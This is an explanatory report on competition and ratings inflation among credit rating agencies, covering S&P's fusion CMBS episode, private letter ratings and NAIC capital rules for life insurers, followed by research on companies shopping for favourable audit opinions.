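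In the rest of the CMBS market, where S&P had not lost its clients, S&P's ratings did not change significantly relative to the other agencies' ratings. This makes it unlikely that S&P had simply become more optimistic about commercial property. S&P's share of fusion deals partly recovered. Compared with Moody's and Fitch, its share was 70 percentage points below its earlier level during the exclusion and 43 points below afterwards.

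This is good evidence, but not proof, that S&P catered to issuers. Baghai and Becker could not test which agency's ratings were more accurate, because none of the fusion deals issued between 2011 and 2014 had defaulted when they wrote. They acknowledge that Moody's and Fitch might have been too strict. They also could not tell whether S&P won back the business with generous ratings or with lower fees.

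Ratings shopping could also explain some of the gap. After 2012, issuers that still doubted S&P's reputation may have hired it only when its preliminary opinion was more favourable than other agencies'. But S&P changed its criteria shortly before issuers began hiring it again, so shopping probably doesn't explain the whole gap.

The number of agencies stayed the same in this episode. S&P already had the staff, data and models to rate fusion deals, but it had lost its clients and much of its credibility. It had little business to lose by being lenient and a lot to gain. New agencies are often in a similar position, which may make them more willing than incumbents to relax their standards.

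### The SEC's case against S&P

In January 2015, the SEC issued two orders against S&P over these events. It alleged that S&P's 2011 statements to investors about the coverage ratios were "knowingly or recklessly false and misleading". It also accused S&P of making false and misleading statements in 2012 in connection with the new criteria, which the SEC said S&P had published to try to re-enter the market.

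The SEC barred S&P from rating fusion CMBS for a year. S&P paid about $58 million to settle the SEC's charges, including those in a separate case about how it monitored its ratings of residential mortgage securities. It paid another $19 million to New York and Massachusetts. The SEC's case concerned what S&P told investors and how it controlled its own procedures, and did not establish that the ratings were too high.

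Because of the ban, S&P had to win back business in another market. When it returned at the start of 2016, investors were already worried that an "arms race" between agencies would let issuers include weaker loans, according to GlobalCapital's *Rating agencies approach a crossroad in CMBS*. Some expected issuers would be eager to hire S&P as an alternative to Moody's.

### New agencies in structured finance

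Flynn and Ghent (2018), in *Competition and Credit Ratings After the Fall*, studied new agencies in structured finance after the financial crisis, when several smaller agencies had entered the market for commercial mortgage-backed securities (CMBS). The period should have favoured honest entrants, because the incumbents had very poor reputations and there were too few deals for an agency to earn much extra by inflating its ratings. Even so, the new agencies gave higher ratings than the incumbents.

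The gap was particularly large for interest-only tranches, which pay investors a share of the interest on a pool of loans but none of the principal. Flynn and Ghent also found "suggestive evidence" that the incumbents became more generous as new agencies gained market share. They used measures of market share that did not depend on the incumbents' ratings, to reduce the risk that those ratings were driving the gains. Becker and Milbourn reported the same shift toward generosity among incumbents rating corporate bonds.

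In 2017, DBRS, one of the new agencies, downgraded a group of AAA interest-only CMBS, mostly issued between 2014 and 2016, according to ThinkAdvisor's *Crisis-Era Lesson on Lofty Ratings Returns in Property Bonds* (2017). It had changed its method to give more weight to the bonds these securities were linked to. A DBRS manager said that investors had not been trading the securities as if they deserved AAA. The downgrades suggest that the original method was too generous, but not that DBRS had chosen it to win business.

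Kroll Bond Rating Agency (KBRA) also downgraded the riskier tranches of a $1 billion CMBS deal that Citigroup and Goldman Sachs had arranged in 2014. The banks had sought preliminary opinions on the deal but hired only Kroll to rate those tranches. This is consistent with shopping for ratings, although the banks might have had other reasons for choosing Kroll.

By the late 2010s, the new agencies DBRS and KBRA had together grown to about 60 percent of the American market for rating residential mortgage-backed securities (RMBS). Van Breemen, Fabozzi and Vink (2022) studied 4,190 tranches sold in the United States and the European Union between 2017 and 2020 in *Intensified competition and the impact on credit ratings in the RMBS market*, a European Central Bank working paper. To see how competition affected ratings, they compared the ratings that a large and a small agency gave the same tranche.

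Moody's and DBRS agreed on 57 percent of the tranches they both rated. DBRS gave the higher rating on 24 percent, and Moody's on the other 19 percent. Competition affected the two small agencies differently. When Moody's gained market share, KBRA tended to become more generous than Moody's, as it might if it were trying to win back clients, while DBRS tended to become stricter than Moody's.

The pattern also held in reverse. When DBRS gained market share, it tended to give higher ratings than Moody's. The agency gaining share was thus usually the more generous of the two, which could mean that leniency wins clients, not that losing clients makes an agency lenient. As with Fitch, an agency's market share can result from its ratings as well as measure the competition it faces.

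van Breemen and colleagues also found that the small agencies, especially KBRA, were more generous than the large ones when rating deals from large issuers. This fits S&P's behaviour in the fusion market. The study measured disagreement between agencies and not defaults, so it cannot show which agency was right. The evidence on structured securities is not unanimous either. The working paper cites Morkoetter and colleagues (2017), who found no sign that agencies biased their ratings to gain market share.

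### Different competitors, different responses

Which competitor gains market share seems to matter for government bonds too. Vu, Alsakka and ap Gwilym (2021), in *Does competition improve sovereign credit rating quality?*, studied ratings of governments around the world between 2000 and 2016. Ratings from Moody's and S&P were higher in periods after Fitch gained market share, but lower after DBRS did.

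The evidence suggests that DBRS entered the market with a relatively lenient policy, so its entry did not lead Moody's and S&P to lower their ratings by setting a strict example. They may have seen Fitch as a close competitor whose leniency they had to match, but responded to DBRS, a smaller agency, by emphasising their own strictness. Alternatively, DBRS may have grown when governments' finances were worsening or regulators were demanding more caution, so the incumbents would have lowered their ratings anyway. Vu and colleagues did find that stronger regulatory pressure on the agencies weakened any tendency to inflate ratings for market share.

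## Private credit ratings since 2018

Smaller agencies also dominate the newer market for private letter ratings, which an agency shows only to whoever paid for them and a few selected parties. American life insurers use these ratings for bonds and loans that mostly have no public rating. Many of these investments are private credit, which consists of loans that investment funds and other nonbank lenders make directly to companies.

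Life insurers' privately rated holdings grew from $46 billion in 2018 to $481 billion in 2025, from 1.5 to 12 percent of their bond portfolios. These figures come from *Rating Without Market Discipline* (2026), a study by Li, Oh and Ricciardi of Columbia Business School, as summarised by Institutional Investor. Moody's, S&P and Fitch together rated about 1,000 private securities in both 2019 and 2023, while the number rated by specialised agencies rose from about 2,000 to 7,000. The Structured Finance Association's *Private Ratings in Focus as Private Credit Market Grows* (2025) cites an SEC estimate that small and mid-sized agencies, including Egan-Jones, KBRA and Morningstar DBRS, issue more than 80 percent of the private ratings that insurers use.

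The smaller agencies compete on speed and price as well as expertise. A first corporate rating from a smaller agency can cost less than half what the big three charge on average, according to Financial Times articles that the European agency Scope Ratings (2026) attached to a regulatory submission. Egan-Jones issued more than 3,600 ratings in 2024 with about 20 analysts. It says its analysts have more than 13 days on average to rate a new deal.

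### How a rating sets an insurer's capital

Regulators require insurers to hold capital, meaning assets beyond what they expect to owe, in case their investments lose money. In the United States, the states regulate insurance and coordinate their rules through the National Association of Insurance Commissioners (NAIC). For each bond, an insurer must hold capital equal to a percentage of the bond's value that depends on its credit rating. The NAIC's system converts ratings from approved agencies automatically. If a bond has no such rating, the insurer can ask the NAIC's analysts, the Securities Valuation Office, to assess it.

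The NAIC sorted bonds into six broad categories until 2021, when it introduced a 20-step scale. The table combines charges from *Giving Life to Private (Rated) Credit* (Gschossmann, Li and colleagues, 2026) and *Market Knows Best* (Drexler and Polacek, 2026).

| Rating | Capital charge before the reform | Capital charge after the reform |
|---|---|---|
| AAA | 0.39% | 0.16% |
| A- | 0.39% | 1.02% |
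| BB+ | 4.46% | 3.15% |
| BB- | 4.46% | 6.02% |

The old categories encouraged insurers to buy the riskiest bonds in each one, because those bonds paid more but required no extra capital. The reform reduced that incentive but made small differences in ratings more valuable. Raising a $100 million bond's rating from BB- to BB+ saved no capital under the old rules, but under the new ones it reduces the requirement from about $6.0 million to $3.2 million.

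### Why an investor may pay for a high rating

S&P's ratings became more informative when it faced competition from Egan-Jones, a rating agency paid by investors. But having investors pay can remedy the conflict of interest under issuer-pays only if they want to learn how risky a bond is. An insurer that has already studied the bond may want a rating mainly to reduce its capital requirement. It can then earn the high yield of a risky bond while holding the capital required for a safer one.

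The borrower and the insurer both benefit from a generous rating, so it matters less which of them pays for it. The outsiders are the policyholders, who depend on the insurer to pay their annuities and life insurance claims, and the regulators who protect them. The insurer's owners bear losses first, but if the insurer holds too little capital, smaller losses are enough to endanger the policyholders.

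In Bolton and colleagues' model, inflated ratings are profitable because naive investors believe them. Here they are profitable because the capital formula treats an AAA rating the same whichever approved agency issued it. Inflating is also less risky for the agency because few people can see a private rating, which lowers the chance that someone notices it is too generous (p in the honesty condition). Even if someone does notice, an insurer that benefits from generous ratings has little reason to leave the agency, so s may be low too.

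Reputation still has some effect. Marc Rowan, chief executive of the investment group Apollo, said in November 2025 that Apollo's insurer, Athene, did not use Egan-Jones. Alternative Credit Investor's *Insurers and private credit* (2025) reports that some insurers refuse to use smaller agencies. When S&P rates an insurer, it replaces any ratings it doesn't trust in the insurer's portfolio with its own assessments.

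Insurers say they use private ratings for a different reason, which is to keep sensitive information confidential. Confidentiality could explain that choice, but not why private ratings would be higher than public ones for the same risk.

### The NAIC study and the quarrel over it

The NAIC's analysts compared in-house assessments of securities with the private letter ratings that replaced them, as ThinkAdvisor's *Private Asset Graders Might Be Easy Graders* (2024) reported. Of 109 securities that moved to a private rating in 2023, 80 percent received a higher rating and 4 percent a lower one. The private ratings were 2.74 notches higher on average, with a gap of 3 notches for small agencies and 1.9 for large ones. All eight increases of six notches or more came from small agencies.

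Insurers chose which securities to move, so honest disagreement could have caused part of this gap. If the NAIC and an agency both made honest, independent errors with a standard deviation of one notch, and insurers switched whenever the private rating was higher, the average gap among switched securities would be 1.13 notches. A gap of 2.74 notches would require errors with a standard deviation of about 2.4 notches. With errors of the same size, the gap would be larger if insurers switched only when they expected a big improvement. The study therefore shows that switching usually reduced capital requirements, but not how inflated private ratings were in general.

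In May 2025 the NAIC withdrew the study for "further editorial work to clarify the analysis presented". It did not say that the figures were wrong. Later that month, Fitch used the study in a report criticising KBRA and other small agencies. KBRA called the research "statistically unsound" and accused Fitch of misleading the market to win private credit business. Fitch stood by its report and said that earlier NAIC studies had reached similar conclusions. In October the Financial Times could not find a revised version of the withdrawn study.

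Fitch, the growing competitor in Becker and Milbourn's study of corporate bonds, was now an established agency accusing newer competitors of leniency. Both Fitch and those competitors had business at stake, since Fitch issued more private letter ratings than Moody's or S&P. In the withdrawn study, the large agencies' private ratings were also almost two notches above the NAIC's assessments, so the study did not clear them of leniency.

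### Do privately rated bonds lose money more often?

Li, Oh and Ricciardi compared how often insurers later recorded impairments on privately and publicly rated bonds with the same NAIC grade. An impairment is a write-down for a loss in value that the insurer does not expect to be temporary. Privately rated bonds were impaired about twice as often, yet agencies downgraded them less often. The Royal Gazette reported that the loss rates were below 1 percent, in fairly good years for credit, and that the difference was equivalent to two or three notches. Li, Oh and Ricciardi estimated that insurers would need $4.5 billion more capital if their private ratings matched public ones.

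In a reply published by KBRA, its employees Cox, Giacone and Halverstadt (2026) object that an impairment is an accounting event, not a default, and that the study counts tiny and huge write-downs equally. These objections limit what the study can show about the size of losses. They do not explain why privately rated bonds had more impairments, unless insurers are quicker to write those bonds down. Insurers value many of them themselves or rely on brokers, so they could just as easily be slower.

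The objection to the capital estimate is stronger. According to Cox and colleagues, the study's best evidence concerns speculative-grade bonds, which make up only about 10 percent of private letter ratings, yet the capital calculation lowers every private rating by two notches.

They also argue in their reply that the shortfall is small even if the method is right. They estimate it at about $4 billion, or 0.5 percent of the capital that life insurers hold. It would reduce the industry's ratio of capital held to capital required from 868 to 830 percent. These ratios imply that required capital is about $87 billion, so the shortfall is almost 5 percent of required capital.

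Absolute Strategy Research calculated that life insurers would need $30 billion to $35 billion more capital to maintain their buffers if private ratings were brought into line with the NAIC's assessments. This figure may be closer to the $4 billion estimate than it appears. If the requirement rose by $4 billion, insurers would have to raise about $35 billion to keep their ratio at 868 percent. The research firm may have used different assumptions, but the comparison shows that an insurer can meet the legal minimum and still lose much of its safety margin.

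Insurers also differ widely in their use of private ratings. At the end of 2024, ten insurers held 55 percent of the industry's privately rated bonds, according to Moody's figures in the articles that Scope Ratings attached. About a quarter of Global Atlantic's bond portfolio had private ratings, compared with 6.7 percent of New York Life's.

### Separating default risk from illiquidity

Drexler and Polacek, economists at the Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago, used yields and defaults to measure ratings inflation in bonds that life insurers bought between 2020 and 2025. Privately rated bonds yielded 1.26 percentage points more than publicly rated bonds with the same rating and similar features. Among publicly rated bonds, the yield difference between A- and BBB-, which are three notches apart, was about 1.20 points, so the extra yield might suggest that private ratings were three notches too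 high.

But investors also demand a higher yield on bonds that are hard to sell, so an illiquid bond can pay more without having an inflated rating. Drexler and Polacek therefore examined insurers' sales. After adjusting for a bond's credit quality and how it was sold, they found that sales raised the yields of privately rated bonds more. If insurers sold their entire holding of a bond, the estimated extra yield was 0.47 percentage points.

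They then compared defaults, counting a bond as defaulted if an insurer reported it in the NAIC's lowest category. Between 2021 and 2025, 64 privately rated and 172 publicly rated bonds defaulted, though far more bonds had public ratings. With other features held constant, the default rate was 0.5 percentage points higher for privately rated bonds, equivalent to about one notch of rating inflation. This difference was significant only at the 10 percent level.

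When bonds were split at BBB+, the difference was 1.3 points, or about three notches, among the safer half, and there was no difference among the riskier half. Drexler and Polacek describe the 1.3-point figure as applying to investment-grade bonds, but the riskier half includes bonds rated BBB and BBB-, which are also investment grade. In a simpler comparison of all investment-grade bonds, 0.43 percent of those with private ratings defaulted each year, against 0.09 percent of those with public ratings.

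Around BBB, one notch of extra default risk adds about 0.57 percentage points of yield. Together with the 0.47 points for illiquidity, that accounts for most of the 1.26-point difference. Treating all the extra yield as evidence of inflated ratings would therefore greatly exaggerate the inflation. Private ratings may cause some of the illiquidity, since buyers have less information about a privately rated bond.

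Privately rated bonds did not default significantly more often than publicly rated bonds with the same yield. This suggests that insurers knew about the extra risk and were paid for taking it. An investor who chose and paid the agency in order to avoid bad bonds should have objected to the ratings. These insurers had less reason to object because the ratings also reduced their capital requirements.

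Drexler and Polacek found rating inflation mainly among safer bonds, while according to KBRA's reply, Li, Oh and Ricciardi's strongest evidence concerns riskier ones. The studies defined failure differently, and defaults and impairments were rare in both. Drexler and Polacek's measure may also miss some defaults, because an insurer's NAIC category for a privately rated bond normally comes from the private rating, and the agency may be slow to downgrade a failing bond. This could hide some inflation, including among riskier bonds.

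### Did the capital reform cause the shift?

Gschossmann and colleagues used the 2021 reform to test whether capital rules made insurers turn to private ratings. The new charges affected insurers differently, depending on the bonds they already owned. An insurer with many A- bonds faced higher charges, while one with many AAA bonds benefited. The researchers calculated how much the reform would have changed the average charge on each insurer's existing portfolio, then compared how the use of private ratings changed at more and less affected insurers.

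Insurers whose exposure to the reform was one standard deviation greater increased the privately rated share of their bonds by an extra 0.77 percentage points, compared with an average share of 1.57 percent before the reform. Insurers with little spare capital responded most strongly, as one would expect if they were trying to save capital. The increase extended to publicly placed bonds with private ratings but not to privately placed bonds with public ratings, so the insurers seem to have wanted the private rating and not just a less liquid investment.

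To measure ratings inflation, Gschossmann and colleagues compared bonds that the same company had issued in the same quarter. Those with private ratings had capital charges 1.9 percentage points lower than those with public ratings, after adjusting for differences in the bonds' terms. The reform led affected insurers to hold bonds that were safer according to their ratings, but correcting for inflated private ratings removed about half of that improvement.

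Drexler and Polacek also found that insurers facing higher charges used more private ratings. In their data, large insurers began to respond in 2018, after the NAIC announced the proposed charges, and the effect had disappeared by 2025. Gschossmann and colleagues instead found that the shift began around the time the reform took effect and kept growing. Drexler and Polacek suggest that stricter reporting rules may have made it harder to inflate ratings. Since 2022 insurers have had to give the NAIC the agency's reasons for each private rating, and since 2024 a missing report has led to a much higher capital charge.

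The reform explains only part of the market's growth. Gschossmann and colleagues estimate that it created $33.3 billion of extra demand for privately placed, privately rated debt by the end of 2024, about 8 percent of the privately rated bonds that life insurers held. The rest of the growth could reflect the expansion of private credit and the capital savings that high ratings already offered under the old rules.

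### What the data say about competition

The reform made high ratings more valuable without changing the number of agencies, so the response to it is evidence about capital rules but does not show whether competition made the agencies more lenient. Drexler and Polacek suggest that agencies offering private ratings competed aggressively by giving higher ratings, but their study does not compare agencies with one another. Cox and colleagues make a similar objection to Li, Oh and Ricciardi's work, whose main data do not identify which agency issued each rating.

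In the withdrawn NAIC study, small agencies gave more generous ratings than large ones. But insurers may have taken their most difficult cases to small agencies, which often specialise in smaller companies or complex deals. The comparison also covered only 109 securities.

Someone at another agency told the Financial Times that issuers had asked the agency to quote ratings for companies that Egan-Jones or HR Ratings, another small agency, had rated BB, and that its own ratings were typically between B- and CCC+, four or five notches lower. The source worked for a competitor, so this is weak evidence of how common such differences are, but it directly describes issuers approaching several agencies.

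Egan-Jones replied that its private ratings had been followed by far fewer defaults than they implied. It also said that its public ratings of 1,170 issuers were on average within 0.19 notches of another major agency's. This agreement is weak evidence about its private ratings, because outsiders can check the public ones.

Li, Oh and Ricciardi argue that secrecy weakens the discipline on agencies, based partly on privately rated bonds that also had a public rating. According to Credit Benchmark's *The Transparency Gap in Private Markets*, privately rated bonds did not have more impairments when they also had a public rating. KBRA objects that this comparison rests on a small group, because more than 96 percent of the bonds had no public rating. Companies with public ratings may also differ from those without them.

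The capital rules and competition probably reinforce each other. The rules give an insurer a reason to seek a high rating, and competition lets it try another agency if the first refuses to give one. With only one agency, the insurer would still want a high rating but would have to accept that agency's opinion or ask the NAIC for an assessment. None of these studies measures how much lower ratings would be in that case.

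### What regulators have done

The Bank for International Settlements, which advises central banks, warned in October 2025 that private ratings of insurers' assets might be systematically inflated. It said small agencies could face commercial pressure to give favourable ratings, but it did not establish that they had given in to that pressure.

In January 2026 Bermuda's financial regulator removed Egan-Jones from its list of recognised agencies. In March an SEC order on the agency's application to rate asset-backed and government securities again questioned whether it could "consistently produce credit ratings with integrity", and cited doubts about its financial and managerial resources. Egan-Jones said that the order did not affect its existing licences and that its ratings were independent because investors paid for most of them. That defence is weaker when the investor is an insurer that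 can hold less capital if the rating is higher.

European rules on rating agencies do not cover private ratings. In 2026 the European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA) asked for evidence on the benefits of private ratings and on whether limited disclosure weakens market discipline, with responses due by the end of May. KBRA told the news service 9fin that it would welcome full regulation of its private ratings. In Britain, an insurer may use a private rating to inform its own assessment of a bond, but not to replace that assessment.

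American regulators have gone further by giving themselves the power to reject individual ratings. Clifford Chance's *NAIC Fall 2025 National Meeting Summary* (2026) reports that the power took effect on 1 January 2026, before the systems for using it were ready. The NAIC's *Invested Assets (E) Task Force August 13, 2026, Minutes* (2026) record that the basic system was working by that date.

*How Insurance Regulators Ensure Insurers Have Enough Money to Pay Claims* (Sonnichsen, Oppenheim and Dunne, 2026) describes the procedure for challenging a rating. If the NAIC's analysts think a rating is unreasonable, they ask the insurers that hold the bond for information and then make their own assessment. They can recommend removing the rating only if it differs from theirs by at least three notches. The insurer and the agency can argue their case, and a group of state regulators decides. If the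 group rejects the rating, the insurer must use another agency's rating or the NAIC's own assessment.

The three-notch threshold protects agencies from challenges over ordinary disagreements, but it allows widespread, moderate inflation. An agency could rate every bond two notches too high without triggering a removal, as long as the NAIC's analysts judged each bond correctly. Even the average gap in the withdrawn NAIC study would be below the threshold. Regulators expect to use the power rarely, in the most egregious cases.

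The NAIC is therefore also developing a process for vetting whole agencies. At present, an agency that applies to have its ratings used only needs to be an NRSRO. At a meeting in August 2026, Fitch recommended comparing each agency's past ratings with the defaults that followed, and said supervisors should not judge agencies by whether their ratings agree. KBRA also opposed pushing agencies towards the same opinions, and wanted the NAIC to focus on each agency's governance, controls and analytical processes. The regulators asked for a revised draft. A test based on defaults would address inflated ratings more directly than a review of procedures, but it could take years to detect a lenient agency.

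## Opinion shopping: do companies get the audit report they want?

A company that expects a bad audit report can replace its auditor with one that seems more likely to give a good report. This is called opinion shopping, and it has worried American regulators since the 1970s. Yet companies that change auditors do not usually get better opinions.

*Internal Control Opinion Shopping and Audit Market Competition* (Newton, Persellin and colleagues, 2016) reviews the early research. Chow and Rice (1982) and Krishnan (1994) found that companies that changed auditor after a bad opinion were not significantly more likely to get a clean one from the new auditor. Many researchers concluded that opinion shopping did not work.

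*Auditor Switching for Opinion Shopping, and Subsequent Audit Quality and Audit Fee* (Choi, Chung and colleagues, 2014) found the same pattern in later data on going-concern warnings, covering 30,333 US company-years between 2004 and 2012.

| Outcome | Kept the auditor | Changed auditor |
|---|---|---|
| Clean last year and clean again | 95% | 89% |
| Warning last year and warning again | 84% | 82% |

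Their figures imply that about 17 percent of companies with a warning changed auditor the next year, compared with 7 percent of those without one. Companies that changed auditor after a warning were only slightly more likely to avoid another warning than those that stayed. Among companies with a clean report, those that changed auditor were more than twice as likely to then receive a warning as those that stayed.

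### Lennox's comparison

Lennox (2000), in *Do companies successfully engage in opinion-shopping?*, argued that researchers should compare a new auditor's opinion with the one the old auditor would have given that year, rather than with the previous year's opinion, as they had been doing. A company in decline may deserve a worse report each year. Changing auditor therefore helps the company if it lowers the chance of a bad report, even if the new report is no better than the last one.

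Nobody can observe the report that a dismissed auditor would have written, so Lennox estimated it in three steps:

1. Fit a statistical model to all companies, including those that kept their auditor. The model predicts the chance of a bad opinion from last year's opinion, the company's finances and whether the auditor is new. Each factor can have a different effect for new and retained auditors.
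2. Use the model to make two predictions for every company, one as if it had kept its auditor and one as if it had switched.
3. Test whether the gap between the two predictions helps to explain which companies switched, after allowing for other influences such as size and rapid growth.

If companies shop for opinions, they should leave their auditor more often when leaving makes a bad opinion less likely. The difference in the chance of a bad opinion between staying and leaving should not predict their choices if they ignore the opinion they are likely to get.

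Suppose a company had a clean report last year but has since lost its main customer. In the model, its chance of a bad opinion is 40 percent if it keeps its auditor and 25 percent if it switches. If it switches and still gets a bad opinion, the change of auditor will look like a failure. But if 100 such companies switched, the new auditors would issue about 25 bad opinions where the old ones would have issued 40. Comparing this year's opinions with last year's would show 25 companies doing worse and none doing better, while Lennox's method would show that switching avoided 15 bad opinions.

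A company can also shop by keeping a lenient auditor. If its chance of a bad opinion is 10 percent with its current auditor and 20 percent with a new one, staying is the better choice. Most companies keep their auditor in any given year, so the evidence of shopping comes from the pattern across thousands of decisions rather than from any single one.

Lennox applied the method to data on British companies from 1988 to 1994 and found that they would have received bad opinions more often if they had made the opposite choices about whether to switch auditors.

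### Dismissals in the United States

Shopping should be harder in the United States, where companies must promptly disclose a change of auditor and any recent disagreements with the old one. *Opinion Shopping and Audit Committees* (Lennox, 2002) tested whether American studies had found no successful shopping because of these rules or because the studies used the wrong method. The data covered 18,445 decisions to keep an auditor and 828 dismissals between 1996 and 1998. Lennox excluded auditors who had resigned, since the company had not chosen to remove them.

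New auditors were harsher than retained ones towards companies that had received a clean opinion the year before, but more lenient towards companies that had received a bad one. Companies with a bad opinion therefore tended to gain by switching auditors, and the estimated difference between how a new auditor and the current one would judge a company strongly predicted dismissals.

In 142 of the 828 cases, or 17 percent, the switch reduced the predicted chance of a bad opinion by an average of 18 percentage points. In the other 686, it raised the chance by 1.7 points. Across all the dismissals, the average reduction was less than two points, which helps explain why earlier studies missed the effect.

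Lennox attributed all 142 dismissals to shopping, but the method cannot show why a particular company dismissed its auditor. Some may have wanted a cheaper auditor, which was the most common reason among companies that gave a reason.

The timing of the dismissals does suggest shopping. Half of the 142 came less than about four weeks before the end of the financial year, or after it, while the median for other dismissals was 85 days before it. Waiting lets a company learn what its current auditor is likely to conclude, and leaves the new auditor less time to find problems.

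Audit committees approved 38 percent of these dismissals, compared with 65 percent of the others. Independent directors were more likely to leave committees that, by Lennox's estimates, had probably disapproved. They may have resigned in protest, or managers may have pushed them out. Companies do not disclose the committee's view when they keep an auditor, so Lennox could not tell how often committees had prevented opinion shopping.

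### Opinions on internal control

Newton and colleagues applied Lennox's method to auditors' opinions on internal control. A material weakness makes that opinion adverse, but if the auditor classes the same problem as a "significant deficiency", the next category down, only the managers and the audit committee need to know. Companies have an opportunity to shop because choosing between the two categories takes a lot of judgement, and they have a reason to shop because outsiders have few other ways to learn about the problem.

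Newton and colleagues found that companies would have received adverse opinions more often if they had made different decisions about keeping or dismissing their auditors. The main sample covered 11,361 company-years from 2005 to 2011 and included 322 dismissals. All the companies had started with one of the Big Four, the four largest audit firms.

The evidence was weaker for moves from one Big Four firm to another and stronger for dismissals late in the financial year. In one set of tests, Newton and colleagues found signs of opinion shopping among the 85 companies that dismissed their auditor in the second half of the year, but not among the 237 that did so earlier. More than half of the late switchers moved to a firm outside the Big Four, compared with a third of the early ones.

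Companies changed auditors in less than 3 percent of company-years, too rarely to account for many clean reports. Regulators had been concerned that auditors were reporting fewer material weaknesses over time, but opinion shopping does not seem to explain the decline. Its estimated effect was no stronger in 2008–2011 than in 2005–2007.

Shopping may still have hidden some serious problems. In 1,124 company-years, the auditor reported no material weakness but the accounts later proved wrong. Newton and colleagues found evidence of shopping in this group too.

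Amin, Eshleman and Guo (2021) found that companies shopped more for internal-control opinions when investors were optimistic, according to a summary by the American Accounting Association. The effect was particularly strong where institutions owned few of the shares.

### Shopping where auditors compete

Newton and colleagues also tested whether shopping was more common where audit firms competed more closely. They used three measures of competition within each metropolitan area:

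- the difference in market share between a company's audit office and its closest rival
- the same difference among offices serving the company's industry
- how concentrated audit fees were among the area's firms

They then split the companies into two halves by how competitive their markets were. When they measured the predicted gap as a difference in probabilities, they found shopping only in the more competitive half, whichever measure of competition they used. But they found it in both halves when they used the raw scores from which the model calculates those probabilities.

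Competition also seemed to matter when the model predicted that a new auditor would be harsher. In the more competitive markets, companies in this position tended to keep their auditor.

These results suggest that competition makes shopping easier, perhaps because firms competing for a company's fees are more willing to accept its view of a doubtful case. But the study mainly compared different places and did not follow what happened when a new competitor arrived, and companies in competitive markets may differ in ways the data do not capture. Among companies that stayed with the Big Four, competition seemed to matter when Newton and colleagues split the markets in half, but they found little sign of an effect when they ranked markets more finely.

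### Warnings that a company may fail

Newton and colleagues found no evidence that companies shopped to avoid going-concern warnings after the Sarbanes-Oxley reforms of 2002, although they did find such evidence in earlier data. But their sample was poorly suited to the question, because it consisted of companies that had started with Big Four auditors, and less than 1 percent had received such a warning the year before.

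Studies of weaker companies reached a different conclusion. In *Do publicly traded companies engage in opinion shopping*, Desai, Kidwell and colleagues (2024) looked only at financially distressed American companies between 2004 and 2015, and included clients of smaller audit firms. They found that companies with a warning succeeded in shopping for a clean opinion, more often by moving to firms outside the Big Four.

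Choi, Chung and their co-authors later studied about 3,560 American companies that had reported a loss or had spent more cash on their operations than they took in. The American Accounting Association's *Opinion-shopping for auditors pays off for troubled firms* (2019) summarises the results:

| Outcome | Shoppers | Other companies |
|---|---|---|
| Received a going-concern warning | 16% | 28% |
| Had a clean opinion before bankruptcy | 45% | 19% |

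The second row covers 142 companies that filed for bankruptcy. Auditors of the opinion shoppers were more than twice as likely to have given investors no warning.

The study classed a company as a shopper if it made the choice that the model predicted would reduce its chance of a warning. Fifty-seven percent of the companies met this definition, many by keeping the same auditor, so the figure does not mean that most companies set out to manipulate their audit report. If the model's predictions are any good, shoppers should receive fewer warnings whatever their motive. The bankruptcy figures show that some of the missing warnings would have been useful to investors, but they are weaker evidence that companies deliberately avoided those warnings.

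The researchers also found that opinion shopping fell sharply between 2004 and 2006, soon after the reforms created a national audit regulator, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board. It then returned to its earlier level.

### Changing the partner or the office

A company can sometimes get a different auditor without changing audit firms. Enron's managers pressured Arthur Andersen into removing Carl Bass, one of its accounting experts, from the Enron account after he had questioned some of the company's accounting. Goldman Sachs similarly pressured Moody's by asking Witt to keep a careful lawyer off Goldman's deals.

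In China, the partners in charge of an audit must sign the report, so researchers can see when they change. *Do Audit Clients Successfully Engage in Opinion Shopping?* (Chen, Peng and colleagues, 2016) used 11,919 observations from 1998 to 2012 and found that companies obtained better opinions by getting their audit firm to replace the partner. Important clients were more likely to succeed, and companies were less likely to succeed if their audit firm was a partnership rather than a corporation. When a company's opinion improved after a switch, the new partner had usually given clean opinions more readily than the old one. The companies that succeeded also had less reliable earnings figures.

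These results may depend on conditions in China, where audit firms competed fiercely, faced little risk of lawsuits and had weak internal quality controls. *Opinion-shopping* (Garcia Osma, Gill-de-Albornoz Noguer and colleagues, 2022) found that companies in Spain successfully shopped for opinions by changing audit firms, but not by changing audit partners.

American companies can also move to another office of the same audit firm. *Opinion Shopping through Same-Firm Audit Office Switches* (Chen, Francis and Hou, 2017) found that companies avoided going-concern warnings this way. Companies don't have to report such a move, so investors may not notice it.

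This kind of shopping may make audit reports more accurate. *Same-Firm Audit Office Switches, Opinion Shopping and Earnings Quality*, an earlier abstract of the research, reports that successful shoppers tended to choose offices that gave few false alarms (warnings about companies that then survived), and that the shoppers' earnings figures were more reliable than those of other companies.

Hou calls this "informational opinion shopping" in an article by the Smith School of Business, *Shopping for a Pretty Picture or An Accurate One?* Managers who believe that their current auditor does not understand the business may look for one who does. Hou's example is a financial institution in Alberta that chose an auditor in Toronto, Canada's financial centre, for its greater expertise.

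### Leniency or a better judgement?

Lennox's method counts a switch as opinion shopping even if the company leaves an overcautious auditor for a more accurate one. Because the opinion alone doesn't show whether outsiders are worse off, researchers look at whether the rest of the company's accounts become less reliable. A more accurate auditor should not have that effect, but one who gives in to the company on the opinion may also give in on other questions.

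Choi and colleagues found signs of auditor leniency after a shopping switch. Companies had larger discretionary accruals (the part of reported profit that depends on accounting judgements instead of cash received or paid) and had to correct their accounts more often. In the later study of distressed companies, errors were more common among shoppers that changed auditor, but not among those that kept the same one. The researchers suggest that new auditors are easier to pressure because they need to keep a client long enough to recover the cost of getting to know it.

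DeFond, Zhang and Zhao (2018), in *Do Managers Successfully Shop for Compliant Auditors?*, examined 1,809 changes of auditor between 2004 and 2015 to compare what auditors allowed before and after a switch. They looked for changes in accounting estimates that raised profits and were at the managers' discretion. For example, a company that assumes a machine will last longer spreads the machine's cost over more years and reports a higher profit now. Such changes occurred in 2 percent of company-years before a switch and about 4.5 percent afterwards.

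Changes outside the managers' control, such as those caused by a lawsuit settlement, did not become more common. Companies that raised their profits through changes the managers did control after switching auditors were more likely to have to revise those profits down later, and their shares performed worse. They also received fewer going-concern warnings. This is good evidence that some companies found auditors who allowed doubtful accounting. It does not show that the auditors were knowingly lenient, since a new auditor may know too little about the company to object.

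A version published in 2025, *Do Managers Successfully Shop for Auditors Who Allow Them to Opportunistically Report Positive News?*, adapted Lennox's method to the same question and found that managers were more likely to dismiss their auditor when switching increased the expected chance of reporting such a change.

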